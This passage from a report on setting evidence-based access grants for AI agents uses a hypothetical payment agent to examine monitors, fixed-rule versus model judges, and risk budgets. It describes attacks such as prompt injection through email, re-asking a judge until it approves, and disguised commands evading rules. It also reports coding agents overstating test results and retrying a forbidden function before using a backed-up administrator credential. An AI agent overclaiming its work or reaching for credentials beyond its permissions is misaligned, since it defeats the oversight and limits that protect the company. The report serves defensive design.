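| 1 hour | 42 | $8,400 |
| 28 hours | 1,170 | $234,000 |

These figures assume the agent works at its usual pace. A compromised agent could work much faster, so the company also needs a limit on tasks per hour. The most the company can lose is then that limit multiplied by the delay and by the maximum loss per task.

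The company can avoid most of the delay by having the payment service check a list of stopped agents before each payment. Suppliers can wait half an hour, so the company can also hold every payment for 30 minutes, and an alarm within that time prevents the loss altogether. However, nobody can recall a leaked password, and even the half-second that AEGIS took to detect attacks was long enough to leak one.

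### What monitoring must show

The miss rate has to be measured on violations that the monitor's developers haven't seen. Anthropic asked Apollo Research to attack its classifier, strengthened it against the attacks that worked, and had Apollo test it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate on real traffic. To show a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence, a company needs 29 new violations if the monitor catches them all, or 46 if it misses one.

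The company should measure alarm load in a trial on its own traffic, because the number of false alarms depends on the number of actions as well as the false-alarm rate. At two minutes per alarm, the payment company's original monitor would take 1.7 hours of a clerk's day, while the version with a second check would take about six minutes. If the clerk can't keep up, the company should count only the alarms that somebody reads when it calculates the miss rate.

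To measure how quickly it can stop the agent, the company can plant a violation in a test system and record the time until every service refuses the agent's requests. The slowest service matters most, because the agent can keep using it. If harm can occur before the stop, the company can't rely on the monitor to prevent it and has to limit the loss by restricting the task's scope.

The monitor also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so neither can mislead it into approving an action. As a result, it can't always tell whether the agent looked up a detail or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer receives only requests to act outside the sandbox, so it can't detect harm done inside. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intent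 could make a harmful request look harmless.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared the final messages of four coding agents with hidden tests and with the log of a gate that checked their requests. One agent claimed more in its report than the hidden tests confirmed. Another tried to use a forbidden function, and the gate refused the request seven times. The agent disclosed this in its final message and said that it had also tried an administrator's credential from a backup file. The attempts appeared in the gate's log but not in the log of the simulated service behind it. The payment company should therefore keep the payment service's record of refused requests as well as the bank's record of completed payments.

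## Choose whether fixed rules or a model decides each request

The payment agent is allowed to read the supplier mailbox because its tasks start there. On one run it opens the email about the invoice it has to pay, and on another it opens 40 emails in which other suppliers quote their prices. A rule that lets the agent read supplier email permits both runs, and the payment service can't distinguish them because no money moves. The policy decision point could instead use a language model to check whether each email relates to the current invoice. This might catch the 40 emails, but the model's result for the same email could also vary from run to run, as the agent's behaviour does.

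### The case for fixed rules

NIST favours fixed rules. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presents ten principles for managing agents' identities and rights. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. They also call for deterministic access decisions, meaning the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer.

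The separation matters because an email can change what the agent tries, but not a limit in the payment service.

One attack the tenets address is the "confused deputy", in which someone who lacks a permission tricks a program that has it into acting for them. For example, a fraudster who can't make the company's payments could trick the payment agent into making one. Biometric Update lists four defences that have to work together: delegation (a record of whose authority the agent is using), least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions. Determinism helps because the fraudster can't get a different answer by repeating the request.

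NIST developed the tenets from public comments and discussions with stakeholders, not from tests, and acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet all of them. Under the tenets, people also get involved when the stakes are higher. A deterministic rule can still be detailed and use the amount, the time or the supplier's history, but it can't use a fact that nobody has recorded.

### Google's case for judgement

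Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, argue that access control has to judge each action on each piece of data, because an agent with access to an application can otherwise read everything in it. They keep fixed rules as a "floor" and add a "ceiling", a reasoning engine that imposes extra checks when an action looks unusual or risky. They keep the floor partly because a system with no fixed rules would be hard to verify. The design has four parts:

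1. Before any request arrives, AI models build a description of the company from personnel, project and document records. It covers who each person or agent is, how sensitive each document is, and what everyone is working on. One entry might say that an employee's current assignment concerns only customers A, B and C.
2. The system collects access logs, signals from devices, and records of agents' prompts, plans and tool calls.
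3. The reasoning engine allows, denies or challenges each request. A fast check uses the facts prepared earlier. A slower one looks for patterns, such as somebody opening 500% more files than their peers, and its findings feed into later decisions.
4. A challenge asks for more evidence, such as a written reason, a touch of a security key or a manager's approval. A containment removes some or all of the subject's access, sometimes until the security team has interviewed the person.

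In the main Beyond Zero example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a secret strategy document. The agent and the employee who prompted it have valid certificates, so the older BeyondCorp check lets them through. Beyond Zero finds that the employee handles only financial-services accounts in the Northeast, while the document is normally read only by the strategy and finance teams. It requires the employee to confirm that the request was intended and get approval from the document's owners. The employee fails these challenges, and the system contains the employee after a slower analysis of recent activity.

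The policy that triggers the challenges is a fixed rule requiring a reader of highly confidential data to have a matching work assignment. The AI supplies the facts the rule needs. The payment company could do the same by having a model label each email with its supplier and invoice, then letting the agent read only emails labelled with the current invoice. The decision would be repeatable as long as the labels stayed the same, but a wrong label would produce the same mistake every time.

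Valente and Zalewski report no measurements. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) write in *Going Beyond Zero* that early internal deployments at Google have improved the detection of access abuse. They give no figures but promise further papers with data. Until those appear, other companies can't tell how often the engine misses abuse or interrupts legitimate work.

### Judges that report their own uncertainty

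Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model*, propose a judge for tasks that no existing policy covers. It works like this:

1. The agent describes its goal in words, such as finding out why a login service is slow.
2. A language model receives the goal, some general principles (such as preferring read-only access) and a list of tools with a risk score for each.
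3. The model writes a list of permissions for the task, calculates the task's risk and estimates its own uncertainty between 0 and 1. The risk can simply be the highest score among the tools.
4. If the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a security officer decides. Otherwise the system approves the task and issues a short-lived token.

Suppose the thresholds are 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. A request to isolate and replace a hacked database requires a firewall tool with a risk score of 9.5, and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75, so the request goes to a person. A request to post a daily count of sales leads has a risk score of 3.0 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so the system approves it. These are invented scenarios, and Fleming and colleagues ran no experiments.

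The judge never refuses anything by itself, so the design depends on officers reading what they approve. The risk calculation doesn't need a model. Once the permissions are listed, ordinary code can look up the highest score without misreading 9.5 as 3.0, as a model might.

Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, use uncertainty differently. Their system controls access on a simulated military network, and eight specialised agents advise a ninth that acts as the policy engine. Three core agents check identity, certificates and threats, and any of them can refuse a request. If none of those consulted does, supporting agents assess matters such as the device's health and the data policy. Each agent i gives a trust score sᵢ and a confidence cᵢ, both between 0 and 1. A fixed formula combines them:

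T = Σ cᵢsᵢ / Σ cᵢ

The system allows the request if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network, such as 0.85 for classified data.

In one example, a drone sends a request to write to a shared data store. The identity and data-policy agents each have a confidence of 0.95, and the threat and device-health agents each have 0.70. All four give a trust score of 1.0, so T is 1.0. If the data-policy agent had instead given a score of 0.2 because it assessed the drone as not entitled to write there, T would fall to 0.77 and the system would refuse the request. If that agent's confidence were 0.50 instead of 0.95, T would be 0.86 and the system would allow the request.

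The formula therefore gives a hesitant objection less weight, whereas Fleming and colleagues treat hesitation as a reason to ask a person. Their approach is safer for access control, where a hesitant objection may still be right.

Roy and colleagues tested their system on 160 synthetic requests, half of which it should have allowed. It decided 95.0% correctly, wrongly allowing three and wrongly refusing five. The same policies written as ordinary if-then rules decided all 160 correctly. The published counts add up to 78 requests to refuse and 82 to allow, not 80 of each, so the system's rates of wrong approvals and wrong refusals are slightly uncertain.

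The rules took 0.7 milliseconds per request, while the agents took 46 to 134 seconds. Without a graphics processor, the system handled about 0.5 to 0.6 requests a minute, or roughly 700 to 880 a day. That is fewer than the payment agent's 1,000 daily tasks, though better hardware would probably help a lot.

This test couldn't show what a model's judgement adds, because the rules already covered every request. Roy and colleagues argue that agents can explain their decisions, recognise new threats and follow a changed policy without new code. To test the claim about new threats, they would need requests that the rules don't cover, labelled by people who hadn't seen either system's answers. They did find that updating the policy document changed the decision without redeployment, but a rule engine that reads its rules from a file can do that too.

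### Whether stated confidence is reliable

A judge's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the judge is right, so 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. Neither project measured this, and Fleming and colleagues leave it to future work. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, an attacker had cloned a drone's certificate. The identity agent rightly refused the request with a confidence of 0.60, while the certificate agent found the certificate validly signed and allowed the request with a confidence of 0.85.

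Calibration also has to be measured for each model. In the hospital audits described earlier, Sonnet 5's confidence apparently predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's did.

Fleming and colleagues suggest estimating uncertainty by measuring how much answers differ when the same model is randomly sampled several times, or when several models are asked. But in their workflow, they only prompt the judge to reflect on how new and complex the request is and give a number. Measured disagreement is better evidence than that number, but it misses consistent errors. If a judge always misreads the same rule, its answers will agree and its uncertainty will look low.

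For an access decision, the payment company needs an upper bound on the share of automatic approvals that are wrong. As with test runs, establishing a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 approvals that somebody else has checked and found correct.

### Text that reaches the judge

The text a judge reads can mislead it. Fleming and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could word its goal so that the judge grants too much. An honest agent that has read a hostile email could also mislead the judge, because the email may influence how the agent describes its task.

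In Roy and colleagues' system, the policy engine, like its advisers, is a model. If compromised, it could grant access alone, because it chooses which advisers to consult and calls the tool that issues the access token. Roy and colleagues maintain that a compromised agent could only block access, which may be true of the advisers. All the agents run on the same model, Llama 3.1, so text that misleads one may mislead several. They didn't test prompt injection.

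In Beyond Zero, text could influence decisions long before a request arrives. If a model labels documents by sensitivity, someone might get a confidential file a lower label by adding "public price list" to it. Every later decision about that file would then rely on the wrong label.

The company can limit the judge to facts from its own records, such as the supplier's number, the invoice and the list of emails already opened. That keeps hostile text out, but it also prevents the judge from reading an email to check whether it concerns the invoice, which is the task the company wanted a judge for. More context helps the judge interpret the request but also gives an attacker more ways to influence the judge.

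### How far a model's decisions vary

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) had Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judge 150 proposed computer operations five times at temperature 0. All five judgements matched in 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. If all cases were equally difficult, this would mean a model departs from its usual answer about 7% to 13% of the time. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, for example if a model refused once and asked for approval the next time. About 4% of replies contained no readable decision, which may also have lowered the agreement.

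This variation means an agent may get a refused request approved by asking again, so the system should store each refusal and return it whenever the same request comes back. Fleming and colleagues propose storing automatic approvals to save time, but storing only approvals would make the problem worse. The agent could keep asking until it got an approval, which would then apply to every later identical request.

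The models also let most attacks through by Jing's count, but Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that no person was present and the agent would approve its own request. The models had been instructed to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. GPT-6 Astra never refused, but it asked for approval in 32.7% of all its decisions. The attack figures therefore describe unattended use and don't show how often the models failed to recognise danger.

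### What fixed checks achieved in the same study

Jing mainly describes a system that keeps the decision outside the model. A planner drafts an action, and a gate with 17 fixed rules allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor runs only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. Each approval works once and only for the exact file that the gate checked, so an agent can't get one script approved and run another.

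| Who decides | Disguised attacks that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every command runs | 98.3% | 0% |
| Fixed rules that check the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| The four-role system | 30.8% | 0% |
| The four-role system in an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |
| One of the three models, following instructions | 89.8% to 100% | 0% to 3.3% |

The first four rows cover 117 attacks and 54 harmless tasks. The models judged a smaller sample of 59 attacks and 30 harmless tasks, so the comparison is approximate.

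Fixed rules failed mostly when an attacker expressed a forbidden action in a way the rules didn't recognise. For instance, a rule that protects a folder by name may not catch a command that uses the folder's old short name. The sandbox did better because it checks which file a command reaches, however the command is spelled. It reduced successful attacks from 36 to 9.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the attacks in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave assessable results, five (7.6%) had an effect. The two rates are similar, but the simulation had predicted none of those five successes. One attack in the real sandbox deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the sandbox restricted deletions only on its own disk volume.

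The gate refused none of the 54 harmless tasks. The sandbox refused six, mainly because its list of permitted folders was shorter than the gate's. A company can avoid many such refusals by using the same list for both.

Fixed rules can also have bugs. Tests of Jing's system exposed four that design reviews had missed. One made the gate refuse every request of two kinds, which looked like strictness. Another let an agent use the same approval twice. But because the rules are deterministic, an engineer who corrects a faulty one can check the correction by repeating the request that failed.

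### Comparing the options

The company could also combine the two by letting a model refuse requests that the fixed rules allow, but never allow requests that the rules refuse.

| | Fixed rules | A model decides | Fixed rules, and a model may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Same request and records, same answer | Five runs agreed in 49% to 71% of Jing's cases | The outer limit is fixed, but the model's refusals vary |
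| Audit | A replay shows which rule applied | The log has an explanation, but a replay may give another answer | Rule decisions can be replayed; the model's refusals may not repeat |
| Harmful request nobody foresaw | Goes through if the rules happen to allow it | The model may recognise it | The model may stop it |
| Legitimate request nobody foresaw | Refused until somebody changes the rules | The model may allow it | Refused until somebody changes the rules |
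| Wrongful denials | None in either study's tests of the rules alone | 5 of about 80 in Roy and colleagues' test | Those of the rules plus those the model adds |

Fixed rules wrongly denied no requests in either study, but this is weak evidence of how they would handle unforeseen work, because both studies used tasks that the rules' designers could anticipate. A company would learn more by checking the rules against past requests, as it would for a task scope.

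A model's explanation gives an auditor a stated reason for a decision, but it doesn't prove that the model decided for that reason. Roy and colleagues also record the policies that each agent retrieved. In a test with seven policies and seven queries, their search ranked the right policy first for six queries and second for the other. With thousands of policies, a judge might decide without the relevant one, but an auditor could at least find that in the log.

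Any audit also needs a complete log. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and 31.32% did with eight processes. Jing stopped the losses by having the processes take turns, which made each write about 4.5 times slower.

Models also cost more than rules. They averaged $0.22 per decision in Jing's study, although the most expensive cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest. With ten actions per task, the payment agent would need 10,000 decisions a day, which would cost $2,200 at the average price. The company could save most of that by calling the judge only for actions that the rules allow and that could do harm.

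### Letting a model refuse but never permit

The combined option has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's quality. For any harmful request:

P(it goes through) = P(the rules allow it) × P(the model allows it, given that the rules do)

The second factor can't exceed 1, so the result can't be worse than with the rules alone. If an attacker takes control of the judge, the approved accounts and the $200 limit still apply. If the judge could override the rules, the attacker could get $10,000 sent to a new account.

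None of these studies tests this combination, though Jing suggests a similar one for future work. The sandbox gives indirect evidence, since it is also a second layer that can only refuse. It blocked 27 attacks that the gate had allowed and let through none that the gate had blocked, but it also caused all the wrongful denials.

Published error rates for action classifiers show how much the benefit could vary. Suppose the payment agent requests 1,000 payments a day, one of them is wrong, and the fixed rules allow them all.

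| Judge added to the rules | Wrong payments per day | Legitimate payments refused per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Error rates from Anthropic's own test | 0.17 | 4 |
| Error rates from the independent test on ambiguous tasks | 0.81 | 198 |
| An attacker makes it allow everything | 1 | 0 |
| An attacker makes it refuse everything | 0 | 999 |

Those rates come from coding agents, so they only illustrate the range. At the better rates, a clerk could review the refused payments in about ten minutes a day. At the worse rates, the reviews would take more than six hours a day, and the judge would catch only about one wrong payment in five.

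Refusals can also do harm. An attacker who gets the judge to refuse every payment can stop the company from paying its suppliers. A refusal partway through a task can leave records inconsistent, for example if the agent pays an invoice but the judge blocks the ledger entry recording the payment. The judge should therefore review a payment and its ledger entry together. It also shouldn't be able to block actions that reduce risk, such as cancelling a payment or revoking a credential.

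The guarantee no longer holds if the company relaxes the fixed rules because it trusts the judge. If it raises the limit from $200 to $2,000, a judge that fails can let through ten times as much per task. The company should set the rules and calculate its maximum loss as if the judge were switched off.

Beyond Zero doesn't fully follow this restriction. Valente and Zalewski expect that the reasoning engine could eventually drop some checks, such as a security-key touch when a person signs in at the usual time and place. This would save employees effort, but a thief who copied those habits would face fewer checks. Under the combined option, the fixed rules would still require the touch, and the engine could only add more checks.

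For the supplier mailbox, the company can start with a narrower rule that lets the agent read only emails from the supplier it is about to pay. This would block the 40 emails from other suppliers without a model. A judge could then look for emails from the right supplier that have nothing to do with the invoice. The company can first run the judge without letting it block anything and have a clerk label a sample of its decisions. If most of its refusals are wrong, the company can drop the judge and keep only the rule.

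## Combine the evidence into a grant with conditions and an expiry

The payment company now has test results, limits in the payment service, a monitor and a narrower rule for the mailbox. To decide how much access they justify together, it can express them in dollars. If p is the upper bound on the violation rate and L is the most that one task can lose, then:

expected loss per task ≤ p × L

Suppose the company has completed only 59 clean test runs, which support a bound of 5%. With $10,000 at risk, the expected loss could be as high as $500 a task. The $200 limit reduces that to $10. To reach $10 through testing alone, the company would need about 3,000 independent clean runs, enough to support a bound of 0.1%.

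| Clean test runs | Most one task can lose | Expected loss per task, at most | Expected loss per day (1,000 tasks), at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | $10,000 | $500 | $500,000 |
| 59 | $200 | $10 | $10,000 |
| 3,000 | $10,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| 3,000 | $200 | $0.20 | $200 |

A monitor adds a third factor, the share of violations it misses, but only if it acts before the money leaves. Suppose a classifier reviews each payment during a 30-minute hold and misses at most 10% of the wrong ones. With 59 clean runs and the $200 limit, the expected loss falls from $10 to $1. For the bounds on the agent's violation rate and the classifier's miss rate to hold together at 95% confidence, the company needs 72 clean runs of the agent and a classifier that catches all 36 of 36 planted violations. The planted violations have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, or the classifier's miss rate will be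 different in use.

The limit is the best value of the three. It lowers the expected loss as much as 2,900 more test runs would, and it still applies when a fraudster writes the email.

### When the expected loss misleads

Two rows of the table have the same expected loss of $10 a task, but if every task on one day goes wrong, the company loses $200,000 with the $200 limit and $10 million without it.

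Such a day is possible because copies of an agent share faults. Without the limit, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day with a violation rate of 0.1% might make one wrong payment of $10,000 every day, or it might work perfectly for 999 days and get every task wrong on the next. Both patterns cost $10,000 a day on average, but a company with $2 million in the bank would survive only the first.

Tests can easily miss the second pattern. If testers do all 3,000 runs in one afternoon with the same ledger, they sample only one day's conditions. A fault that appears only when the ledger moves to a new financial year won't show up. Testers can vary the date and the state of the ledger, but only in ways they think of.

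The company can limit the worst day directly by requiring a person's approval for payments beyond a daily total of $50,000. If payments of up to $200 normally add up to about $40,000 a day, that limit would rarely be reached. It would cut the worst day from $200,000 to $50,000, whatever the cause.

Averages are also a poor guide to irreversible harm. A regular supplier will usually return a wrong payment, but the company can't take back a published salary table. It could value that leak at $1 million and multiply by a small violation rate, but the $1 million would be a guess. The grant should make actions that risk such harm impossible or require a person's approval every time, however low the measured violation rate is.

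### Risk budgets

In December 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed putting a number on the risk of access to classified documents. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the group wanted to judge each transaction by its chance of being compromised, instead of labelling a document once according to the damage its disclosure could do. Showing a document once on a secure screen, for example, is less risky than handing over a paper copy, although the label is the same.

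JASON suggested measuring risk in tokens. One token would cover the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on screen for a day, and people could trade tokens for different kinds of access. But *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) points out that JASON gave no method for calculating the risk of an access or the value of a token.

Cheng and colleagues at IBM and the US Department of Defense define risk as the value of the information multiplied by the probability of unauthorised disclosure. Their system allows a request if the risk is below a "soft boundary" and refuses it above a "hard boundary". In between, it allows the request with precautions such as extra auditing, and deducts the risk above the soft boundary from the requester's risk budget. The budgets add up to the total risk the organisation will accept. A fund manager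 who occasionally needs confidential research on one stock could read it without permanent access to the research on every stock.

The probability comes mainly from the reader's temptation to leak. With the settings in their example, the formulas are:

t = 10^(d − c) / (11 − d)

P = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − t))

Here d is the document's sensitivity level and c is the reader's clearance, both from 1 to 10. For a document at level 5, P is 5.6% if the reader's clearance is 5, 21% if it is 4, and almost 100% if it is 3. Suppose the document is worth $100,000 and the soft boundary is $6,000. A reader with clearance 4 creates a risk of about $21,000, so the system charges the excess, about $15,000, to the reader's budget. A separate term, left out here, covers accidental disclosure.

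Cheng and colleagues call these probabilities guesses, and argue that every access policy rests on guesses. One sign of the guesswork is that, with these settings, P never falls below 4.7%, even when the most trusted reader opens the least sensitive document. Taken literally, that would mean about one in 21 of the safest accesses causes a leak. The formula can rank requests by risk, but it doesn't measure how often people leak.

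They also suggest basing decisions on the variance of the loss as well as its average. This would distinguish the two patterns of wrong payments above. The standard deviation of the daily loss is about $10,000 if the agent's failures are independent, and $316,000 if they all happen on one day in a thousand.

IBM's prototype applied the method only to people, while fixed rules governed what programs could read. A budget suits people partly because their employer can reward those who get good results with little risk. For an agent, the budget would have to be a counter outside the model, and any reward for using less of it would go to the team that runs the agent.

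For the payment agent, the expected loss on each payment is at most its amount multiplied by the bound on the violation rate. At 0.1%, that is 15 cents for a $150 payment and $5 for a $5,000 payment, assuming that large payments are no more likely to be wrong than small ones. A budget of $50 a day then covers $50,000 of payments. But if an attacker controls the agent, the violation rate is 100% and the company could lose the full $50,000. If better test results halve the bound to 0.05%, the same budget covers $100,000 of payments, which doubles the possible loss in a day.

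A risk budget therefore helps the company decide which requests a clerk should review, but the company still needs a separate limit on the total it could lose. Budgets may be more helpful for controlling access to data. Reading one employee's salary could use little of the day's budget, while reading the whole table could use all of it, even if the agent spread the reads over many tasks.

### The Safety Margin Ratio

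Shi and colleagues, whose undecidability argument appeared earlier, propose deciding on each action with a ratio:

Safety Margin Ratio = trust / risk

Trust is the product of several scores between 0 and 1, which cover where the agent's information came from, how certain and consistent the model is, whether the tool is reputable, and how safe the tool's output is likely to be. Risk is the highest of three scores, for the confidentiality of the data, the difficulty of undoing the action, and how far the damage could spread. The system carries out the action if the ratio of trust to risk reaches an upper threshold, refuses it if the ratio is below a lower threshold, and asks the user if the ratio is in between.

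The ratio is based on the factor of safety in engineering. A bridge that can hold 20 tonnes and carries 10 has a factor of 2, which is meaningful because strength and load are both in tonnes. The trust and risk scores have no units. Like the weighted scores in zero trust, the trust score isn't a measured rate. The risk score leaves out likelihood and isn't an amount of money. Multiplying the trust scores can also make an agent look less trustworthy simply because somebody checked more things. For example, five scores of 0.9 multiply to only 0.59.

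One of the two cases Shi and colleagues work through is based on an incident in December 2025. A phone agent bought tickets by tapping the screen so fast that payment apps froze the users' accounts. Trust is 0.18 and risk is 0.9, so the ratio of trust to risk is 0.2, and the system blocks the taps because the threshold is 1.2. But trust can't exceed 1, so at a risk of 0.9 the ratio can't exceed 1.11, and no agent could reach the threshold in those apps, however carefully it behaved.

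In the other case, an advertisement contains hidden text instructing the agent to transfer money. The ratio is 0.027, below the threshold of 1.5. Under the scheme's own rule, the system should refuse the transfer, but it asks the user to confirm it.

Shi and colleagues refer to calibrated thresholds without saying who would calibrate them or how. A company could do it by collecting many actions, labelling the harmful ones and counting how often harm occurred at each value of the ratio. But it would then have measured violation rates, which it could use directly. It could also calculate a ratio by dividing the loss it accepts by the loss it expects, both in dollars. If it accepts a loss of $1 a task and expects $0.20 based on its evidence, the ratio is 5, and everyone can see what a change in the threshold would cost.

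### The Agentic Trust Framework

Organisations can already adopt schemes for deciding when an agent should get more access. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) treats autonomy as something an agent earns in levels, which are named after jobs.

| Level | What the agent may do | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read and report | None | None |
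| Junior | Propose actions for a person to approve | 2 weeks | None |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | 4 weeks | Above 95% |
| Principal | Act alone within an approved domain | 8 weeks | Above 99% |

Promotion also requires a security review, evidence of business value, no critical incidents at the current level and approval from named people. A significant incident automatically demotes a Principal.

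The framework's 99% accuracy requirement allows one error in 100, but the framework doesn't specify a sample size or confidence level. Its minimum times don't make up for this, because two agents can meet the same time and incident criteria with very different amounts of evidence. In eight weeks, the payment agent does 56,000 tasks, and a clean record would support an upper bound on its error rate of about 1 in 19,000. An agent that does one task a day would do only 56 in that time, and a clean record would support a bound of about 1 in 19.

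The accuracy figures are also too low for payments. At 99%, the payment agent could get ten tasks wrong every day. For promotion to Senior, the framework counts how many of the agent's recommendations people accept. In its one example, a hospital IT team approved more than 95% of an agent's recommendations without changes. The recommendations may have been good, or the reviewers may have stopped reading them. Planting errors in some of the recommendations would show which.

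The framework requires adversarial testing only for Principals. But it lists automated customer refunds as work for a Senior, and an agent doing that work reads text written by customers. A company should base the testing requirement on who can write to the agent, whatever its level.

The gradual order is still sensible. A Junior payment agent would propose payments for clerks to check, which would produce labelled results on real email before any money is at risk. An Intern can't propose a payment, so its two weeks give hardly any evidence about payments.

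### Microsoft's Conditional Access for agents

Conditional Access, part of Microsoft's identity service Entra ID, decides whether to issue an access token each time a subject requests or refreshes one. For people, a policy can require a second sign-in factor or a laptop that passes a health check. Microsoft's *Design Conditional Access Posture for Agents* explains that agents can't meet such requirements because they have no interactive session. The only condition a policy can check for an agent is therefore its risk level (low, medium or high), and the only control is to block it. As a partial exception, Microsoft is previewing device checks for agents that have their own user accounts and run on managed machines.

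According to Microsoft, five signals contribute to the risk level:

- the agent uses resources it doesn't normally use
- its sign-ins suddenly increase
- it repeatedly fails to get access to something
- it acts for a user whose own account looks risky
- an administrator confirms that somebody has compromised it.

Microsoft compares each agent with a baseline of its normal activity. All the detections are offline, so they run after the activity has happened. Microsoft's descriptions of these signals give no sample size, miss rate or false-alarm rate.

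The signals are much better at detecting a stolen credential than a mistaken agent. If the payment agent pays a regular supplier twice, it uses its usual resources at its usual pace and is never refused access, so its risk level stays low. The policy also doesn't apply when Entra ID doesn't issue the token, for instance when the agent uses an API key. If an agent works through a clerk's delegated access, Microsoft treats the clerk as the subject and applies the clerk's policies.

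A company has to switch this protection on. Microsoft warns that Entra ID allows every token request from an agent unless a policy blocks it, although a Microsoft-managed policy can block high-risk agents automatically.

Custom labels, which administrators can attach to agents, may be the most useful feature for a grant based on measurements. Microsoft's example is an approval status with values such as "Finance_Approved". The payment company could keep that label on an agent only while the test evidence is valid, and block every agent without the label. Microsoft also offers access packages that expire, and it prompts a named sponsor to decide whether to renew them. Permissions that an administrator grants directly have no built-in expiry.

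### A finished grant

The payment company's grant could look like this. It assumes that the company compares payments with approvals overnight, as in the discussion of monitoring.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Subject and owner | The payment agent, under its own identity; the head of accounts payable is responsible for it |
| Configuration | The signed record with version 14 of the instructions; attestation must match it |
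| Tasks | One English email from a registered supplier, leading to at most one payment |
| Limits | Approved accounts only. Without a clerk's approval: $200 per task, $600 per supplier per week, $50,000 per day for all copies together. At most 60 tasks an hour. No changes to the account list |
| Evidence on ordinary email | 6,000 routine emails and 600 requests to change an account, all different, one run each, no violations. Upper bound 0.073% at 95% confidence; acceptable rate 0.1% |
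| Attacker | Anyone who can email the company, with unlimited attempts. The company assumes that this person controls the agent |
| Evidence on the limits | Testers inserted forbidden payments on every path they had listed, and the payment service refused them all |
| Monitor | A classifier reviews payments during a 30-minute hold. A program compares all payments with approvals every night. The payment service checks a list of stopped agents before each payment |
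| Possible loss | Expected: at most $0.20 per task on ordinary email. Worst case: $50,000 per day |
| Expiry | 30 days or 30,000 tasks, whichever comes first |

The loss calculation leaves out any reduction from the classifier, because the company hasn't yet measured its miss rate. The expiry limits the expected loss over the life of the grant to $6,000 (30,000 tasks at $0.20 each).

Some events should void the grant before it expires:

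- A part of the configuration changes in a way that voids the test results.
- Requests to change an account exceed 6% of email in a week. At about 7%, the combined bound would pass 0.1%.
- The nightly results lead the sequential test to reject the agent, for example after three wrong payments in 260 tasks.
- A single payment breaks one of the limits.

The last event needs a different response from an ordinary mistake. The company expects an occasional wrong payment within the limits. A payment of $300 without approval would mean that the payment service had failed, so the company should stop every agent that depends on it.

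The policy decision point can enforce all this with fixed rules. Before it issues each short-lived credential, it checks that the attestation matches, the expiry date hasn't passed and nobody has voided the grant. If any check fails, the agent can still draft payments for clerks to approve. Reviewing 1,000 drafts a day at two minutes each would take clerks about 33 hours, so the company should decide in advance which invoices can wait.

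Renewal can use results from real work because the nightly comparison labels every task. If the company found 20 wrong payments in 30,000 tasks and the mistakes were unrelated, the upper bound on the error rate would still be just below 0.1%. The company should investigate each mistake anyway, since 20 with one cause would suggest a fault that a fraudster could exploit.

### Signs of a bad assessment

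A company that buys an agent will often receive somebody else's assessment. These are reasons not to base a grant on it:

- **A score has no denominator.** "99% safe" could mean one violation in 100 runs, with an upper bound of 4.7%, or 100 in 10,000, with an upper bound of 1.2%.
- **The tests used another configuration.** The usual case is a developer's score for the model alone.
- **Nobody has stated the attacker.** The assessment should say who can write text that the agent reads, how many attempts they get and whether they can adapt.
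- **The rule is vague.** For example, the assessment counts "incidents" without defining them.
- **The score has no units.** The buyer can't put a trust score of 0.8 into a loss calculation.
- **The assessment gives an average loss but no worst case.** The buyer then can't tell what a fault in every copy would cost.
- **Nobody tried to break the limits.** The assessment should list the forbidden requests that testers sent.
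- **The approval has no expiry.** It will outlast the configuration and the work that the testers examined.

A missing violation rate doesn't always rule out access. The buyer can assume a rate of 100% and check whether the limits alone keep the calculated loss acceptable. They may well be enough for an agent that only sorts email into folders. The payment company would face a loss of up to $50,000 a day, and would have to lower its limits or run its own tests on the agent.
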